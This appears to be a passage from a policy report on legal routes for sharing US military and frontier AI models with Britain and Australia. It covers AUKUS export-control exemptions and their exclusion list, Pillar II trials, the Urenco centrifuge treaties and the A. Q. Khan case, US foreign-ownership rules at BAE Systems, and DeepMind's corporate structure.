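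A memorandum is faster, since officials can sign one as soon as they agree on the words, but binding agreements can also be quick. According to the government's statement in Hansard's *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy*, the MDA had to be before Congress for only thirty sitting days in 1958, and it came into force a month after signature. The first AUKUS agreement took effect less than five months after the three countries announced their partnership. The 2024 amendment took almost seven months from the secretaries' memorandum to entry into force, even though it mostly continued existing cooperation. For AI, passing the new statute would probably take longest, since companies would lobby over it.

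Once Congress had passed the statute, the speed of sharing would depend on the annexes. If every new model needed another 60 days before Congress, the ally would often receive it just as something better came out, but letting officials add any model they liked would mean Congress had approved very little. It would be reasonable to let officials add hosted models on their own but require them to notify Congress before they sent weights abroad for the first time.

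The binding agreement is more durable, but by less than its 68 years suggest. The United States can refuse any particular transfer under the MDA by finding the risk unreasonable, and it can leave the exchange of information with a year's notice. Britain could not appeal either decision to a court. The agreement has probably lasted mainly because both countries want it. Pitt-Rashid told the Lords committee that American scientists value having a separate group of experts at AWE challenge their work, but agreed that Britain benefits more overall. An AI agreement would be more likely to survive a change of president if Britain had something comparable to offer, most obviously AISI's testing.

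Even so, a statute would protect Britain's access better than a memorandum. If a memorandum promised continuous access and the Commerce Department then required a licence, the licence requirement would prevail. If the exemption were in law, a president who wanted to end access would have to use the agreement's own procedure or go back to Congress.

Legislators also need to know what their governments have promised, which they did not in the case of the Quebec and Hyde Park papers. In the United States, Section 123 solves much of this problem by requiring hearings and giving Congress time to object. Scrutiny is weaker in Britain. The Lords committee noted that Congress would examine the 2024 amendment more closely than Parliament could. In Hansard's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026), the committee's outgoing chair quoted a witness who called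 the British system "a weak and insufficient mechanism for securing meaningful accountability". A binding agreement would therefore do more to inform legislators in Washington than in London, unless the British government promised Parliament additional reports.

The AUKUS governments combined a binding agreement with a non-binding understanding, and the same approach would suit the running case. A memorandum could give the British agency hosted access within weeks, for uses that a disclosure official had approved, while Congress considered the statute. The US agency could end this access if the legislation failed. It should wait for the binding agreement before sending Australia a copy of the weights, because it could not reliably get the copy back.

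## Moving AI technology under AUKUS

Britain and Australia can already receive some American military AI under existing agreements. Pillar I of AUKUS is the submarine programme, and Pillar II covers other advanced military technology, including AI and autonomy. Since September 2024, companies and government agencies in the three countries have been able to send each other much of their military technology without an export licence.

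The exemption removes the licence and nothing else. Officials still have to make a foreign disclosure decision before anyone shares American classified information.

### Who can trade without a licence

The State Department controls American arms exports through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR. The regulations apply to everything on eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*, which includes firearms, military software and the know-how for making and using weapons. In late 2023, Congress told the department to exempt Britain and Australia once it found their export controls comparable to American ones. The US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) rule made the exemption effective from 1 September 2024. Transfers can qualify even if they are not for an AUKUS project.

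The current text, section 126.7, is in eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*. It sets five conditions:

1. The technology must go to, or stay within, the territory of Australia, Britain or the United States.
2. The sender, the recipient and any broker must each be an eligible party. This means an American person or company registered with the State Department, a national government department of one of the three countries, or a British or Australian organisation on the department's list of Authorised Users.
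3. The item must not be on the Excluded Technology List.
4. The transfer must not exceed the value at which the department has to notify Congress, or involve making significant military equipment abroad.
5. The exporter must follow the usual rules on telling the recipient of physical goods which export restrictions apply.

A British or Australian company applies through its own government to become an Authorised User and signs a set of terms. That government and the State Department both vet the company. When one commenter called the second check counterproductive, the department replied that approval by both governments made the vetting comprehensive. More than 700 organisations had joined by the end of 2025, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2025).

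Once both parties are eligible, the exporter checks the lists and decides whether each transfer qualifies, without having to ask the department first. This is much faster than applying for a licence, but an exporter that decides wrongly has broken American arms export law. The department will explain the wording of the Excluded Technology List, but it won't confirm whether a particular product is on it.

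Everyone with access to the technology must be eligible, including subcontractors and freight companies that need to see what they are shipping. If one party is ineligible, the whole transaction needs another form of permission. For AI, the parties could include the company that runs the data centre. A server in Sydney counts as Australian territory, but if the server's owner could read a controlled model stored on it, the owner would have to be eligible too. Some encrypted transfers of unclassified technical data do not count as exports, so a cloud company that cannot decrypt the files may not need to be eligible.

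The department's final rule, in December 2025, made two useful changes. National government departments in Britain and Australia now qualify without enrolling, so both agencies in the running case are already eligible. The rule also added a separate exemption for contractors supporting the three countries' armed forces. Commenters had pointed out that the original exemption applied only within the three countries, while much military work happens outside them. An Australian contractor embedded with Australian troops abroad may now bring them equipment that the United States originally licensed for export, as long as it is not on the Excluded Technology List.

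The exemption does not cover Canada or New Zealand, the other two members of Five Eyes. Canada has an older exemption, which is limited to unclassified items. The State Department rejected a commenter's proposal to let Britain or Australia approve the onward transfer of unclassified equipment to NATO and Five Eyes countries. A British company that receives American targeting software under the exemption therefore needs Washington's approval to sell it to Canada. The same applies to weapons it makes with American know-how.

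### What the Excluded Technology List removes

Some of the exclusions follow from American law and others from policy, and the State Department declined to publish its reasons for each. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126*, a copy of the list from December 2025, never mentions AI. It excludes equipment by military function, and with it the software and know-how directly related to that equipment. These entries are the most likely to affect AI:

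| What the list excludes | What this could mean for AI |
|---|---|
| Items under the international missile control regime, except flight control systems for drones | Guidance software for missiles and for some long-range drones |
| Certain sonar systems, whether classified or not | Software that recognises a submarine by its sound |
| Classified electronic systems for intelligence | Models designed to find meaning in intercepted signals |
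| Classified cryptographic systems | Models designed to make or break codes |
| Certain anti-tamper technology that is not yet installed in the product it protects | Designs and spare parts for a sealed computer that holds a model |
| Items that the State Department adds individually to the Munitions List under Category XXI, unless it decides otherwise | Possibly a new kind of AI system that fits nowhere else |

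The anti-tamper entry does not exclude the sealed computer that American engineers might send to the Australian agency, provided the protective devices are already inside it. The engineers would still need a licence to send the devices separately or to explain to Australian staff how they work.

The list was longer when the department proposed it in May 2024. It would have excluded some source code, the human-readable form of software that programmers edit. Five commenters objected, arguing that engineers in different countries need each other's source code to build a system together, and the department dropped the exclusion. It also dropped flight control systems for drones from the list after companies argued that it had interpreted the missile rules too broadly. Both changes help makers of autonomous weapons. Without the source code, a British company could run an American program but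 would struggle to adapt it to a British drone.

To measure the list's effect, the State Department compared it with three months of licence applications for Britain and Australia. About 18 per cent were for items that the list excluded. The department processed those applications in 16.6 days on average. Congress had set limits of 30 days for work under a government-to-government agreement and 45 days for everything else. For most companies, an excluded item therefore means a delay of a few weeks rather than a refusal. But the 18 per cent figure does not measure how important the applications were. The average also comes mostly from familiar kinds of equipment, so an application to export a capable new AI model could take much longer.

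At their meeting in Singapore on 30 May 2026, the three defence ministers supported "expeditious and practical steps" to narrow the list of excluded technologies. Their statement is published in the UK government's *AUKUS Defence Ministerial Joint Statement* (2026) and the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore*. The State Department had already committed to reviewing the list every year for the first five years, but in its December 2025 rule it rejected every request to shorten the list.

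Washington has since loosened the rules on undersea drones in a different way, by changing what counts as a weapon. The Munitions List measures a drone's autonomy by how long or how far it can run without human help. From September 2025, the relevant entry covered uncrewed vessels that weigh more than 3,000 pounds and are designed to run alone for more than 24 hours or 70 nautical miles (US State Department, 2025). The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that the department issued another rule on 18 September 2026, which narrowed the controls on some uncrewed underwater vehicles from 19 October. As of early December, the department does not appear to have shortened the Excluded Technology List.

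### Classified items and records

Companies repeatedly asked whether they could use the exemption for classified items, and the State Department confirmed that they could. Companies must still follow their own country's security rules, which for American contractors means the US government's industrial security manual. The department no longer requires a signed certificate promising not to pass a classified item on, because the British and Australian governments have given that promise in advance and Authorised Users accept it when they enrol.

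The 2024 rule also made it easier for some dual nationals to work on classified projects. A British or Australian citizen who also holds another nationality may receive American classified items if they have a clearance equivalent to Secret or higher and are a regular employee of an eligible organisation. This applies even if the other country is under an American arms embargo. The employer of a cleared Canadian or Indian engineer in London who has no British or Australian citizenship still needs separate American permission.

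None of this changes how information is marked. One commenter asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to review their classification policies, so that they would stop routinely marking defence equipment in ways that prevent sharing with Britain and Australia. The State Department answered that this was outside the scope of its rule. A model marked NOFORN therefore still cannot be shared with either ally, even if their agencies are eligible parties and the model is not on the exclusion list.

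Anyone who uses the exemption must keep a record of each transfer. The record must describe the item, name the recipient and the person responsible for sending it, and give the stated use, the date, the method of transmission and the number of any customs filing. Companies may choose their own record-keeping system, but the department will not accept records that satisfy only British or Australian law.

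These requirements suit shipments and documents better than AI. Sharing technical data counts as a transfer even if nothing physical moves, so any answer from a hosted model that contained controlled know-how could be a transfer that must be recorded. The host would probably have to log every answer automatically. Exporters must also estimate the value of each transfer, even if it is a conversation with a model. The department lets them choose the formula as long as they use it consistently. One company might value a copy of a model at the price the customer pays, while another might use the cost of training it, which for a frontier model could easily exceed the limit.

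### The British, Australian and dual-use rules

Australia and Britain also eased their own controls on exports to their AUKUS partners. Australia's Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 ended the permit requirement for most exports of controlled technology to Britain and the United States, but tightened the law on passing it to other foreigners, including some already in Australia. Britain issued an open general licence, which gives registered exporters standing permission for many transfers within AUKUS if they follow its conditions. Both measures took effect on the same day as the American exemption.

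Each country keeps its own list of exclusions. The State Department says the three lists will never match perfectly because they refer to different national control lists and laws. A joint project may therefore need a licence in one direction only. For example, an American company could send a program to Adelaide without a licence, but the Australian engineers could need one to send their improved version back.

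The Commerce Department controls exports of "dual-use" goods and software, which have both civilian and military uses, and of some less sensitive military items. In April 2024 it removed most of its licence requirements for exports to Britain and Australia, treating both countries almost as favourably as it treats Canada. Some of its rules are now looser than the State Department's. Several commenters complained that Commerce lets companies send many missile-related items to the two allies without a licence, while the State Department still requires one for most missile-related items on its own list. The State Department replied that it controls more sensitive technology and has no duty to match Commerce's rules.

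Mondaq's *Export control exemptions facilitate US defense and sensitive technology trade*, a summary by lawyers, says the ITAR exemption covers "most commercial defense trade" between the three countries. This seems right for conventional equipment, but the exemption's effect on AI depends more on which department controls the item.

### Three items under the rules

Suppose a company in Virginia has written unclassified software that picks out vehicles in a drone's video and helps an operator aim at them. A company in Bristol wants to adapt it for a British drone. Software for aiming weapons is on the Munitions List, so the State Department's rules apply. If the Bristol company is an Authorised User, the American company can probably send the program and its source code without a licence.

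Whether the companies need a licence could depend on the drone. The missile control regime covers many drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more, and the exclusion list removes software directly related to those drones from the exemption. The list's exception for drones mentions only flight control, so the software that flies a long-range drone might qualify for the exemption while the software that aims its weapons does not. The companies would also need a licence if the software formed part of an excluded intelligence system, or if the deal included manufacturing armed drones in Bristol.

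It is harder to tell whether the exemption covers a classified military model. If an agency designed the model to interpret intercepted signals or break codes, the exclusion list almost certainly rules it out. A model that plans supply convoys may fit only Category XVII of the Munitions List, which covers classified items not listed elsewhere. The exclusion list has no separate row for Category XVII, so a classified planning model appears to qualify for the exemption, although a less secret model for recognising submarines might not.

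General-purpose models fit this scheme badly, because the same weights can plan a convoy and help break a code. Much of the list depends on what engineers "specially designed" an item to do, which suggests that an incidental ability would not be enough to exclude a model. The State Department could take a stricter view, so before sending a model abroad, an agency or company would be wise to use the department's formal procedure for deciding which entry describes a product.

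The weights of a commercial frontier model are not normally on the State Department's Munitions List, because the developer did not design the model for a military purpose, so an exemption from the department's rules does not affect them. The Commerce Department controls their export instead. Its June 2026 letter to Anthropic made no exception for Britain or Australia, although both governments had spent years negotiating licence-free trade in more dangerous items.

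| Item | Department in charge | Does the AUKUS exemption apply? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified targeting software for a drone | State | Probably | A long-range drone, or a deal to manufacture armed drones abroad |
| Classified military model | State, if a company exports it | It depends on what the model is designed to do | A purpose in intelligence, codes or sonar, or a NOFORN marking |
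| Commercial frontier model's weights | Commerce | No | Adapting the model for military use, or adding it to the Munitions List |

Moving frontier models onto the Munitions List would not necessarily help Britain and Australia. If the State Department added the models under Category XXI, they would automatically go on the exclusion list unless the department chose to keep them off it. Both countries would want the decision that adds the models to also keep them off the exclusion list.

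### What the exemption does for the three requests

The US agency in the running case could give the British agency access to the model, or send the weights to Australia, without relying on the exemption. The State Department says the exemption covers only transfers that depend on ITAR for their legal authority. Direct transfers between governments, through the Foreign Military Sales programme or a cooperative agreement outside ITAR, follow separate rules. Such a transfer would therefore depend mainly on the disclosure decision and the security terms the governments agreed. If the model contained Restricted Data, the exemption could not be used to transfer it.

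The exemption would be more useful to the company that built the original model. American law treats technical help with a weapon as an export, even if the engineer brings no documents or equipment. The company might therefore need a licence to install the model in Canberra, train the Australian staff or repair the model after an update. Under the exemption, its engineers could start as soon as officials had approved the disclosure, provided the model was not on the exclusion list.

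The London laboratory could apply to become an Authorised User, and the training method it wants might qualify as technical data. But the State Department says that any defence article made with know-how sent under the exemption remains subject to ITAR, so the laboratory would need American permission to send such an article outside the three countries. A company that makes only military equipment is used to this. A laboratory that wanted to use the method in a commercial model for customers around the world would have to show that the model was not a defence article, or keep its defence and commercial work completely separate. It might reasonably decide the method was not worth the trouble.

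### What Pillar II has shared

The three countries could share AI models for an agreed trial well before the exemption existed. In April 2023 Britain hosted the first AUKUS trial of AI and autonomy, in Wiltshire. British and Australian drones flew as a single swarm and searched for military vehicles. Engineers from the three countries exchanged the models that recognised the targets, and retrained them while the drones were in the air. The British Ministry of Defence called both steps world firsts. The models were presumably small ones for recognising vehicles, which are far easier to share than a general-purpose system trained on intelligence files.

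Later trials took place under harder conditions. In South Australia in late 2023, the partners used jamming, lasers and interference with satellite navigation against robotic ground vehicles to find out where their autonomy would fail. In 2024 they took a project called Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies to Project Convergence, an exercise led by the US Army. Drones from the three countries searched for targets there, with the aim of finding them faster and at less risk to soldiers. In the summer of 2025, during the Talisman Sabre exercise, a team in Australia controlled the Royal Navy's uncrewed submarine Excalibur off Plymouth, some 10,000 miles away.

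These trials tested whether the three forces' machines could work together. Public accounts give much more detail about what the partners attempted than about how often a drone found the right target or mistook a lorry for a tank. Without such figures, it is hard to judge whether a shared model performed better than each country's own.

Pillar II now concentrates on undersea drones. At their May 2026 meeting in Singapore, the defence ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project", to develop payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles. Delivery is to start in 2027 (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). The British defence secretary said the partners would produce sensors and weapons for these drones, partly to protect cables and pipelines (Australian Department of Defence, *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore*, 2026). The joint statement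 also lists surveillance, strikes, mine clearance and hunting submarines as uses for the drones.

The project will soon run into the exclusion list. An undersea drone that hunts submarines needs software to interpret sonar, and the list excludes certain sonar systems even when they are unclassified. It also excludes design and manufacturing know-how for parts used only in classified payloads. The governments can share these things through their own channels or license them quickly, but the exemption may not cover the part of the project where a small company with a good algorithm could help most. The ministers promised at the same meeting to narrow the list, and this project would be a good test of that promise.

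On 13 September the US Navy and the Royal Navy launched an exercise torpedo from the vehicle Excalibur at a test range in Scotland. Rafidiarimanda (2026), in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, notes that the United States and Australia had developed this type of torpedo together, so all three partners had contributed. The launch was meant to prove that the torpedo and the vehicle could work together. It advanced the undersea project but did not test whether AI could choose a target or decide when to fire.

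The October trials off Southern California had more to do with AI. Singsit's *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (2026) reported that the three countries were testing autonomous and crewed systems together. Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026) describes two British programs from the exercise. One, from the company SEA, predicts how well underwater communications will work in a particular stretch of sea. The other, from DAS, lets a group of undersea vehicles divide tasks among themselves when they cannot reliably reach a commander, which is valuable because radio signals barely travel under water. The companies explained the programs' purpose, which is weaker evidence than a measured result.

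Pillar II has announced modest funding for new ideas. In July, Australian Defence Magazine's *AUKUS Pillar 2 Challenge winners announced* (2026) reported awards of 6.2 million Australian dollars to three companies under a maritime innovation challenge. That could pay for useful prototypes, but not for training a frontier model.

Britain and the United States announced a separate partnership on defence AI and autonomy in September 2026, without Australia. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) says it brings together the British Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. They are to work on "trusted and interoperable" systems for use at sea and in the air, and on protecting critical national infrastructure. The infrastructure work is close to what the British agency in the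 running case wants. The partnership gives the agency someone to ask, but a plan to cooperate does not by itself authorise anyone to release a classified model.

### Slow delivery or secret delivery

Critics have complained for years that Pillar II produces trials and announcements but little that soldiers can use. Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces first Pillar II signature project* acknowledges criticism that Pillar II has progressed slowly compared with the submarine programme. The partners announced their first signature project more than four and a half years after AUKUS itself. *AUKUS Turns Five* (Edel, 2026), a September 2026 review for the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the partnership with having "built the scaffolding for deterrence" but says it must now prove that the scaffolding can bear weight.

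In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver*, published by the Australian think tank ASPI on 3 December 2026, Bryce Barros argues that a successful experiment gives armed forces equipment only if it leads to decisions to develop, buy and use it. Barros would start with a military problem that the three countries share, then ask whether existing equipment or better coordination could solve it. Only the remaining gaps would need new technology. Barros would judge Pillar II by how well its products meet agreed military requirements and how long it takes to go from agreeing on a need to first putting a product into service.

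Officials reply that much of Pillar II is classified, so outsiders see only a fraction of what it has delivered. This is plausible, since a government that had given its submarines a better way of recognising Chinese vessels would have good reason to keep it secret. But the reply also makes the programme almost impossible to criticise, because the public cannot tell a secret success from a failure.

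Barros's measure could partly solve this problem. The governments could publish how many projects had entered service and how long each had taken, without describing any of them. If those numbers were too revealing, the governments could share them privately with legislators who have the right clearances.

Secrecy also does not explain all of the delay, because some of the obstacles are public and have nothing to do with sensitive weapons. In February 2026, more than four years into AUKUS, the Australian Department of Defence's *Australia-UK Defence Industry Dialogue* (2026) recorded that Australian and British ministers had agreed to speed up work on barriers such as staff mobility and security clearances. A company can have an export exemption and a willing partner abroad and still wait months because its engineer lacks a clearance that the partner's country accepts.

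## Companies that already hold another country's secrets

An export exemption lets a company receive foreign technology, but it does not determine who inside the company may see it or how much the owners may learn about it. Urenco and BAE Systems have worked under detailed rules on these points for decades. Urenco enriches uranium for nuclear power stations with technology that several governments classify. BAE Systems, a British defence company, does secret work for the Pentagon through an American subsidiary, and the British parent may not see that work.

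### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

Most nuclear power stations need uranium with a higher proportion of uranium-235 than natural uranium has. A gas centrifuge raises that proportion by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. The same machines can enrich uranium for bombs, so governments keep the designs secret.

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing centrifuges in the 1960s, and in March 1969 their ministers agreed to form a joint company. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the German pilot plant went to the Dutch town of Almelo "for political reasons". The three governments signed a treaty there in 1970. The treaty (UK Government, *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, 1971) gives each country the right to an equal stake and bars each from exploiting the centrifuge commercially on its own.

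A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the work, and its decisions must be unanimous. It settles questions about classification, approves the sites of major plants, and decides whether information, equipment or licences may leave the three countries. The company must carry out the committee's orders. Each government can therefore veto an export of joint technology, even if another country's engineers invented it.

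The company owns the inventions from the joint research. A government that receives a partner's secret may not lower its classification without the partner's consent. The company must do its best to meet all orders from customers in the three countries, and it has to meet them if the customer's country provides any extra finance needed.

### How A. Q. Khan took the designs

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Two years later he spent about two weeks at Almelo helping to translate German designs for a newer centrifuge into Dutch. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copies of designs and details of the companies that supplied the parts. Khan then led Pakistan's enrichment programme, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted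 him in his absence of attempted espionage, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

Pakistan had bought many of its centrifuge parts openly in Europe, and supplier governments tightened their export controls on such parts in the 1980s. The rules on staff also became stricter. The 1970 treaty had largely let each country decide which of its workers could see secrets. A treaty signed in Cardiff in 2005, when France joined the collaboration, bars anyone who is not a national of one of the four member countries from seeing anything marked Confidential or above, unless all four governments agree. The members must also register their Secret and Top Secret documents and check them every year. After a leak, the country concerned must tell the others what it has done to prevent another.

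None of these rules is in the published 1970 text. The Cardiff treaty does not mention Khan, and it came thirty years after he left, so other worries may have contributed. The nationality rule would have stopped Khan but not a disloyal Dutch engineer.

### Black-box supply

The Cardiff treaty, in the UK Government's *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom* (2007), also governs the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which now makes the centrifuges. Urenco and the French nuclear company Areva, whose enrichment business is now part of Orano, each took half of ETC. Urenco and Orano both use its centrifuges in their own plants and compete for customers.

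People in the industry call the arrangement a "black box", although the treaty does not use the phrase. The customer receives complete centrifuges and runs them without learning how to make them. The treaty requires the governments to ensure that owning shares in ETC, the manufacturer, does not give anyone access to classified information. Orano owns half of ETC but therefore has no right, as a shareholder, to see the drawings. In return, both owners are entitled to as many centrifuges as they certify they need, and ETC may not discriminate between plants in the four countries.

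A plant operator still learns a good deal by running the machines, such as how well they perform and how often they fail. This became a problem when Urenco wanted to build a plant in the United States.

### A European plant with American secrets

Urenco's plant in Eunice, New Mexico, meets about a third of American demand for uranium enrichment, according to Power Magazine. It operates under a 1992 agreement between the United States and the three governments party to the Treaty of Almelo. The Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, prints the English text under the title *Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden, de Bondsrepubliek Duitsland* (1992).

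The European governments let their centrifuge technology into the United States for peaceful use only. The United States needs their written consent to use the information for any other purpose, and it may not pass the technology to a country outside the agreement. But American law treats some of the data the plant produces as Restricted Data, so without a nuclear cooperation agreement the United States could not normally send it even to the company that designed the machines.

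The negotiators' solution was to let Urenco receive only data that was "not new" to it. The procedure works as follows:

1. Urenco writes a guide to the classified data it expects from the plant, based on its experience in Europe. The guide covers normal performance, extreme values and the ways in which centrifuges fail. The US government has to accept it.
2. Before any data goes to Urenco, a classification officer at the plant compares it with the guide.
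3. If the data falls outside the expected range, the officer holds it back and the US government examines it. American officials can ask Urenco to show that it already knows such things, but they may not reveal the data while asking.
4. If the data is new, the governments look for a way to keep such data from reaching Urenco, or negotiate a nuclear cooperation agreement that would allow its return.

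The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also checks a broad random sample of what Urenco has received, usually once a year. The agreement describes new data as "a remote possibility", which is reasonable because Urenco had already run the machine for years.

Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, records in its entry *Agreement between the three Governments of the Kingdom of the Netherlands* that the agreement entered into force on 1 February 1995, and lists no termination. The initial term of thirty years has ended, so the automatic fifteen-year extension has presumably begun.

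A further agreement, the UK Government's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (2012), covers any later American plants that use ETC's machines and restricts access to some data by employees' nationality. If ETC receives data that is new to Areva but not to ETC, its French employees are not allowed to see it. The same applies to its British, Dutch and German employees if the data is new to Urenco.

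### Britain's request for military fuel

In June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help re-establish a supply of reactor fuel for defence. British submarine reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) examines whether Britain's partners could refuse.

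The Almelo treaty forbids the joint company to make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, but it does not mention submarine fuel. Outside the partnership, it bars only commercial use of the centrifuge, so Britain could build a separate military plant. Neither treaty's committee has an explicit power to stop ETC from supplying that plant with centrifuges. The partners could still block the sale by telling their representatives at ETC to vote against it, but that would be an internal company decision, and the public might never learn the reasons.

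The Dutch government told its parliament that when Urenco began, Britain reserved the right to use the technology for national defence, and that Urenco had to cooperate. Germany had made no public statement by the time of the analysis in July. France is unlikely to object, since its own naval fuel comes from a plant with ETC centrifuges. The partners will therefore probably agree. The same question could arise if several governments jointly fund a commercial AI model and one later wants a version for its armed forces, so their agreement should settle in advance whether the others can object.

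### American rules on foreign owners

The United States uses company law and security clearances, rather than a treaty, to protect secrets held by foreign-owned firms. Under eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, an American company is under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest can direct its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, such a company cannot get a facility security clearance, the official approval to hold secrets on its premises, until it has dealt with the problem.

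The remedy depends on how much power the foreign investor has over the company. *Mitigation Agreements*, published by the Pentagon's industrial security agency, DCSA, gives the example of a British investor with 10 per cent of the votes and no right to choose a director. A board resolution may be enough there. A Danish company with 25 per cent and a seat on the board would need a security control agreement. Foreigners who effectively own or control a company normally have to accept a special security agreement or a proxy agreement.

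Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner keeps a say in the business and appoints one or two directors, who have no clearance. The board also includes three "outside directors", all cleared American citizens, and one or two cleared American executives. The outside directors and the executives form a Government Security Committee, which oversees classified and export-controlled work without the owner's representatives. The company may still need a special government finding before it sees the most sensitive material, including Top Secret information and Restricted Data. A 2018 defence law waives this requirement for some subsidiaries of British, Canadian and Australian companies.

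A proxy agreement takes much more control away from the owner. Three American citizens with no previous connection to either company take over the owner's votes and run the business. They need the owner's approval only to sell or mortgage a substantial part of the company, merge it, dissolve it or file for bankruptcy. The company must be able to survive independently, and the owner's staff may not make routine business visits. In return, foreign ownership no longer limits which secrets the company can receive. The owner keeps a valuable investment but cannot tell the company what to research.

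Both kinds of agreement last five years, with a compliance review every year. They also require a plan to control emails, telephone calls and video meetings.

The law firm Squire Patton Boggs reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon proposed extending its foreign-ownership reviews to contractors and subcontractors without classified work. Under the proposal, an AI developer with large foreign investors could face a review even if it sold the Pentagon only an unclassified model.

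### How BAE Systems works in America

BAE Systems says its American subsidiary, BAE Systems, Inc., had sales of $18.6 billion in 2025 and has nearly 41,500 employees. The subsidiary operates under a special security agreement with the US government and its British parent. BAE Systems' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the subsidiary's outside directors as retired or former members of the American armed forces and intelligence agencies. They must act "first, in the US national security interest" and only then in the interests of the company and its shareholders. The parent's policies apply to the subsidiary unless they conflict with the agreement or with American national security.

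The British government holds a special share that keeps BAE's parent company under British control, and the company's rules require most of the parent's directors to be British. BAE has a separate deed with the Australian government. One group can therefore serve three governments, each with its own conditions.

The head of BAE's American subsidiary also sits on the parent company's board. This gives the board a member who knows its largest foreign business well, but that director must keep American secrets from the other directors, who still have to decide how much to invest there. BAE's size suggests that shareholders tolerate this arrangement. However, the report is the company's own account, and it does not cover how often secrets have passed between the subsidiary and the parent.

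### The two models compared

| | Urenco and ETC | BAE Systems, Inc. |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the secret? | The companies own the technology, but governments jointly control its classification and export | The US government controls the secret, and the subsidiary works with it under contract |
| Who may employ whom? | ETC can give classified work to cleared nationals of the four member countries, and to others if all four governments agree | The subsidiary normally needs American citizens with American clearances |
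| What may the parent know? | Nothing classified merely because it owns shares, though it learns from running its own plants | Business plans and results, but no classified work without American permission |
| Who settles disputes? | A committee of governments, then direct talks, then arbitrators | The US government, which can withdraw the clearance |

Any government that is party to the Almelo or Cardiff treaty can block arbitration under it by objecting on security grounds. The 1992 agreement on the American plant provides only for consultation.

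### What an AI developer could copy

BAE's arrangement would be fairly easy to apply to an American AI developer with a foreign owner, since it regulates directors, staff and communications rather than machines. But it would probably disrupt an AI company more than it disrupts BAE, which can keep a secret American radar apart from a British warship. A frontier developer builds many products on the same few models and training methods. If its American staff found a better method during classified work, the parent could not use it, and the two halves of the company would gradually end up with different technology.

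The arrangement also does little for the London laboratory in the running example. It lets a foreign-owned company handle American secrets with American staff, but the laboratory has British staff and wants to use an American training method in London. A treaty like Almelo would fit better. The two governments could agree on how to classify the method, who may work with it and where the results may go, and British officials could clear the laboratory and its employees. A later section considers whether Google DeepMind could work this way.

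Several other parts of the Urenco model could also apply to AI. A joint committee could approve data centre sites and any transfer of model weights. Members could receive a guaranteed share of computing time, much as ETC's owners are entitled to centrifuges. Governments could also separate the company that develops a model from the companies that sell services based on it, so that investors could fund the research without seeing it.

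The "not new" test would be harder to copy for AI. Urenco could describe in advance almost everything a centrifuge was likely to do, but nobody could do the same for a general-purpose model's answers. The test might work for narrower technical data, such as how often chips fail during training.

Black-box supply depends most on hardware. Hosted access is similar, since the customer can use an AI model without receiving its weights. If the customer wants the model on its own premises, the supplier needs a sealed computer like the one suggested earlier for the Australian agency. A thief who extracted the weights would have a working model, whereas Pakistan needed several years to make centrifuges even with Khan's designs.

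The black box would not have stopped Khan, because he took the designs from people who needed them for their work. An AI developer's training methods are exposed in the same way. If the London laboratory received the American method, the method's security would depend mainly on which employees could read it, and a sealed computer would help little.

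## What would happen to Google DeepMind in London

The London laboratory in the running case could be Google DeepMind, whose staff in London and California build Google's Gemini models. If the US agency had made its classified model from a copy of Gemini, the engineers who designed Gemini would need American permission to see the classified version. If the US government also restricted Gemini, many of them could lose access to the model they built.

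### What Alphabet owns in London

Demis Hassabis and two co-founders started DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it four years later for £400 million, according to *London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), a Bloomberg column reprinted by ThePrint. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* lists a registered office in London for DeepMind Technologies Limited, the main British company. A British holding company owns it, and Google's American parent, Alphabet, controls both.

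DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 show that the company depends on Alphabet for almost everything. Other Alphabet companies bought £1.3 billion of research from DeepMind that year and employ the people who do the research. Google LLC, the main American company in the group, promised in writing to keep DeepMind solvent for at least a year. After depreciation, DeepMind's furniture and fixtures were worth £176,000 and its computers were worth nothing. A British order addressed to DeepMind alone would reach very little, although British courts could also deal with Google's other companies in London.

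The computers that train Gemini must therefore belong to another part of Alphabet. Google has described training Gemini on its own chips across several data centres, without saying where they are. In September 2025 it announced plans to invest £5 billion in Britain, including in a data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to boost AI research*. No public source appears to show that Google trains frontier models there.

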